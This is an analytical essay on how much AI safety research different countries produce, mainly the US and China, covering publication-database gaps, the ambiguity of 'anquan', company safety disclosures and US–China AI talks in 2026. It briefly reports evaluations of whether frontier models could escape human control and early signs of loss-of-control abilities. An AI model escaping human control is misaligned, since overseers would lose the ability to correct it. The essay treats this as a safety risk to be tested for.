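As with the model for finding AI patents, the papers this model wrongly tags and the ones it misses nearly cancel out, so there are about 92 true safety papers (73.1 / 0.798) for every 100 it tags. But ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of its test articles were about safety, while the model tags only about 2% of AI papers in the whole corpus, so its accuracy on ordinary AI papers could be quite different.

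The latest figures, on ETO's *AI safety* page, credit the United States with 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 and China with 6,772. Germany, Britain and India follow with between 2,300 and 2,600 each. The two earlier editions, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, show a strange trend:

| Years covered | Safety articles | US share | China's share | US share of top-cited | China's share of top-cited |
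|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The American share of articles halved in two editions, probably because of the database rather than a fall in American research. The reported American total fell from about 13,500 articles in the second edition to 11,829 in the third. That fall can't be real, because the only change in the years covered was that 2024 replaced 2018, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The ten leading countries together account for only 56% of the latest articles, even with full counting, so a large share of the rest probably have no recorded country.

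### What the count misses

The American lead would disappear if ETO's corpus included Chinese safety papers at 57% of the rate for American ones. Coverage that low is possible. A rough estimate for OpenAlex, based on natural-science journals, is 48%, and at that rate China would have about 14,100 safety articles, more than the United States. China's true count is probably lower, since AI researchers have more reason than natural scientists to write in English. Still, the American lead in safety research is much less certain than China's lead in AI papers overall.

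Japan's count is incomplete for a different reason than China's. Many Chinese papers never enter the corpus, but plenty of Japanese papers do, and ETO then drops any without an English title or abstract. Japan has 931 articles, 116 fewer than Italy, so counting a modest number of Japanese-only papers would move it up the table. South Korea is tenth for top-cited articles but outside the top ten by total. Nobody has measured how much safety research exists only in Japanese or Korean.

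India's count, by contrast, is probably inflated. It grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, but India has a high share of the world's retractions, so some of the new papers are probably worthless. Its articles average 13 citations each, against 48 for American ones, partly because so many of them are new.

Adding the Chinese-language papers back would raise the harder question of what to search for, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The newsletter issue *ChinAI #343* called the subject "Safety/Security" when it translated a 2025 report by a Chinese government research institute. A search for *anquan* would find papers on runaway AI alongside papers on network defence, data protection and censorship.

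Chinese officials use *anquan* just as broadly. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security, such as hostile forces using faked video to stir up unrest, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), a Washington think tank. A paper on detecting faked videos of party leaders would count as *anquan* research in Beijing, but whether it counts as AI safety in ETO's data depends on the wording of its English abstract.

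### Counting a narrower kind of safety

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts only papers about the risks of the most advanced models, and distinguishes safety from security. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. By April 2026 there were 57 papers a month and 28 key groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

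These numbers are far lower than ETO's. If China's total in ETO's data grew at a steady rate, it reached about 2,100 papers in 2024, or roughly 180 a month. Concordia was finding about a twelfth as many at the start of that year. Most of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research must therefore be about something other than frontier models, such as making image classifiers more robust or explaining their decisions.

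Concordia's growth figures need some care too. The rise from about 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026 is based on two single months, and researchers tend to post papers in bursts around conference deadlines. Concordia also developed a risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab, the state-backed laboratory that co-wrote about one in ten of the papers Concordia counted, so it is not a detached observer. But a rise from 15 papers a month to 57 is too large for either point to explain away.

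Conference papers offer another check. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It used separate classes for frontier risks and misalignment, for reliability and explainability, and for ethics and fairness, all of which ETO combines. Applying the same method by country would give a much cleaner comparison of frontier safety work, but it would leave out everything written in Chinese because the conferences publish in English.

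No public count from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine Chinese-language and English safety papers under a single definition. Concordia's data probably come closest for frontier risks, because Concordia follows the Chinese research groups directly.

### What companies disclose

Twenty of Concordia's 28 key groups are at universities. ETO's ranking of companies shows that paper counts are a poor guide to the firms building the models. Its top ten includes IBM, with 241 safety articles, and the German engineering company Bosch, with 93, but OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing from the list.

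The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to measure company behaviour more directly by checking 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of these releases had published safety results for that specific model, nine of them by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

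Counts of published safety evaluations miss tests that companies keep private. DeepSeek reportedly runs its own frontier-risk evaluations without publishing them, according to SCSP. SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure also gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models and includes no American releases, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies disclose less than their rivals.

The record on formal promises, however, is consistent with the SemiAnalysis count. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signers of the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese signer had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. DeepSeek was not among the Chinese companies that renewed a similar domestic pledge that year.

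Companies' safety practices changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists several examples. Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, with tests by outside evaluators. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu reviewed GLM-5.3 before releasing it in stages. A running total since 2021 changes little after such a shift. For example, five more releases with published results would raise the SemiAnalysis figure from 3.6% to 4.2%.

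### Two arguments about slowing down

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, calls the case against an American slowdown in AI the "but-China" argument. Its proponents hold that slowing down makes the world safer only if China also slows down or is careful anyway. They claim that China neglects safety and will do neither, so the United States would lose its lead without making the world safer.

ETO's figures give this argument some support. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, a companion to the first safety edition, the United States had 36% of top-cited AI papers and China 31%. In safety research the split was 58% to 20%. Missing Chinese journals can't easily explain that contrast, because they would lower China's share in both fields. China does seem to specialise less in safety, at least in English, but it still does a substantial amount of safety research and has ranked second in every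 edition. ETO also estimated that safety made up only about 2% of AI research worldwide, so if a small share counts as neglect, most countries neglect safety.

The opposing argument is that China does more safety work than Americans think, so an agreement is possible. Thorbecke also points to a Shanghai laboratory that tested five open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control. Beijing's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, names loss of control as a risk. The Carnegie Endowment describes a network, launched in February 2025, that China calls its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

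Correcting the count would have little effect on either argument. Suppose the true number of Chinese safety papers were 14,000 instead of 6,772. The but-China argument depends on whether the Chinese government would accept limits and its companies would obey them, and 7,000 more university papers are poor evidence about that. Officials' statements are better evidence. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". SCSP adds that the Chinese military's published doctrine shows little sign that anyone there wants restraint.

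The case for an agreement needs only enough Chinese specialists to design tests and check the other side's results. Concordia's 28 groups look like enough, and papers missing from the databases could only raise that number. It is harder to show that people with power listen to these specialists. SCSP thinks they have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries, which mainly disagree over whether to put control of information or speed of adoption first. Thorbecke's argument, that a party obsessed with control has little incentive to let machines escape it, doesn't depend on researchers.

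More papers don't guarantee safer models either. While the number of Chinese papers was rising, Concordia AI was running its own tests of frontier models. According to the headline of its report on the first quarter of 2026, listed in *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Such results matter more than publication counts to anyone deciding whether to trust a rival's models.

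### What the two governments have said

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

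Neither side agreed to slow down. Before the talks, Donald Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that this was China's position too. He had also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. This claim is a version of the but-China argument based on competition, not on how much safety research China does.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. In its account, China said that the countries should "prevent the security risks of AI" and keep it under human control. The Chinese original probably uses *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", so a reader can't tell whether Beijing meant runaway models, faked videos or both. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

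None of these statements cites a count of papers. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account of the talks. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he expects the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before release and how they keep people responsible for oversight. If they do, each government will learn something about the other's laboratories that no publication database records.
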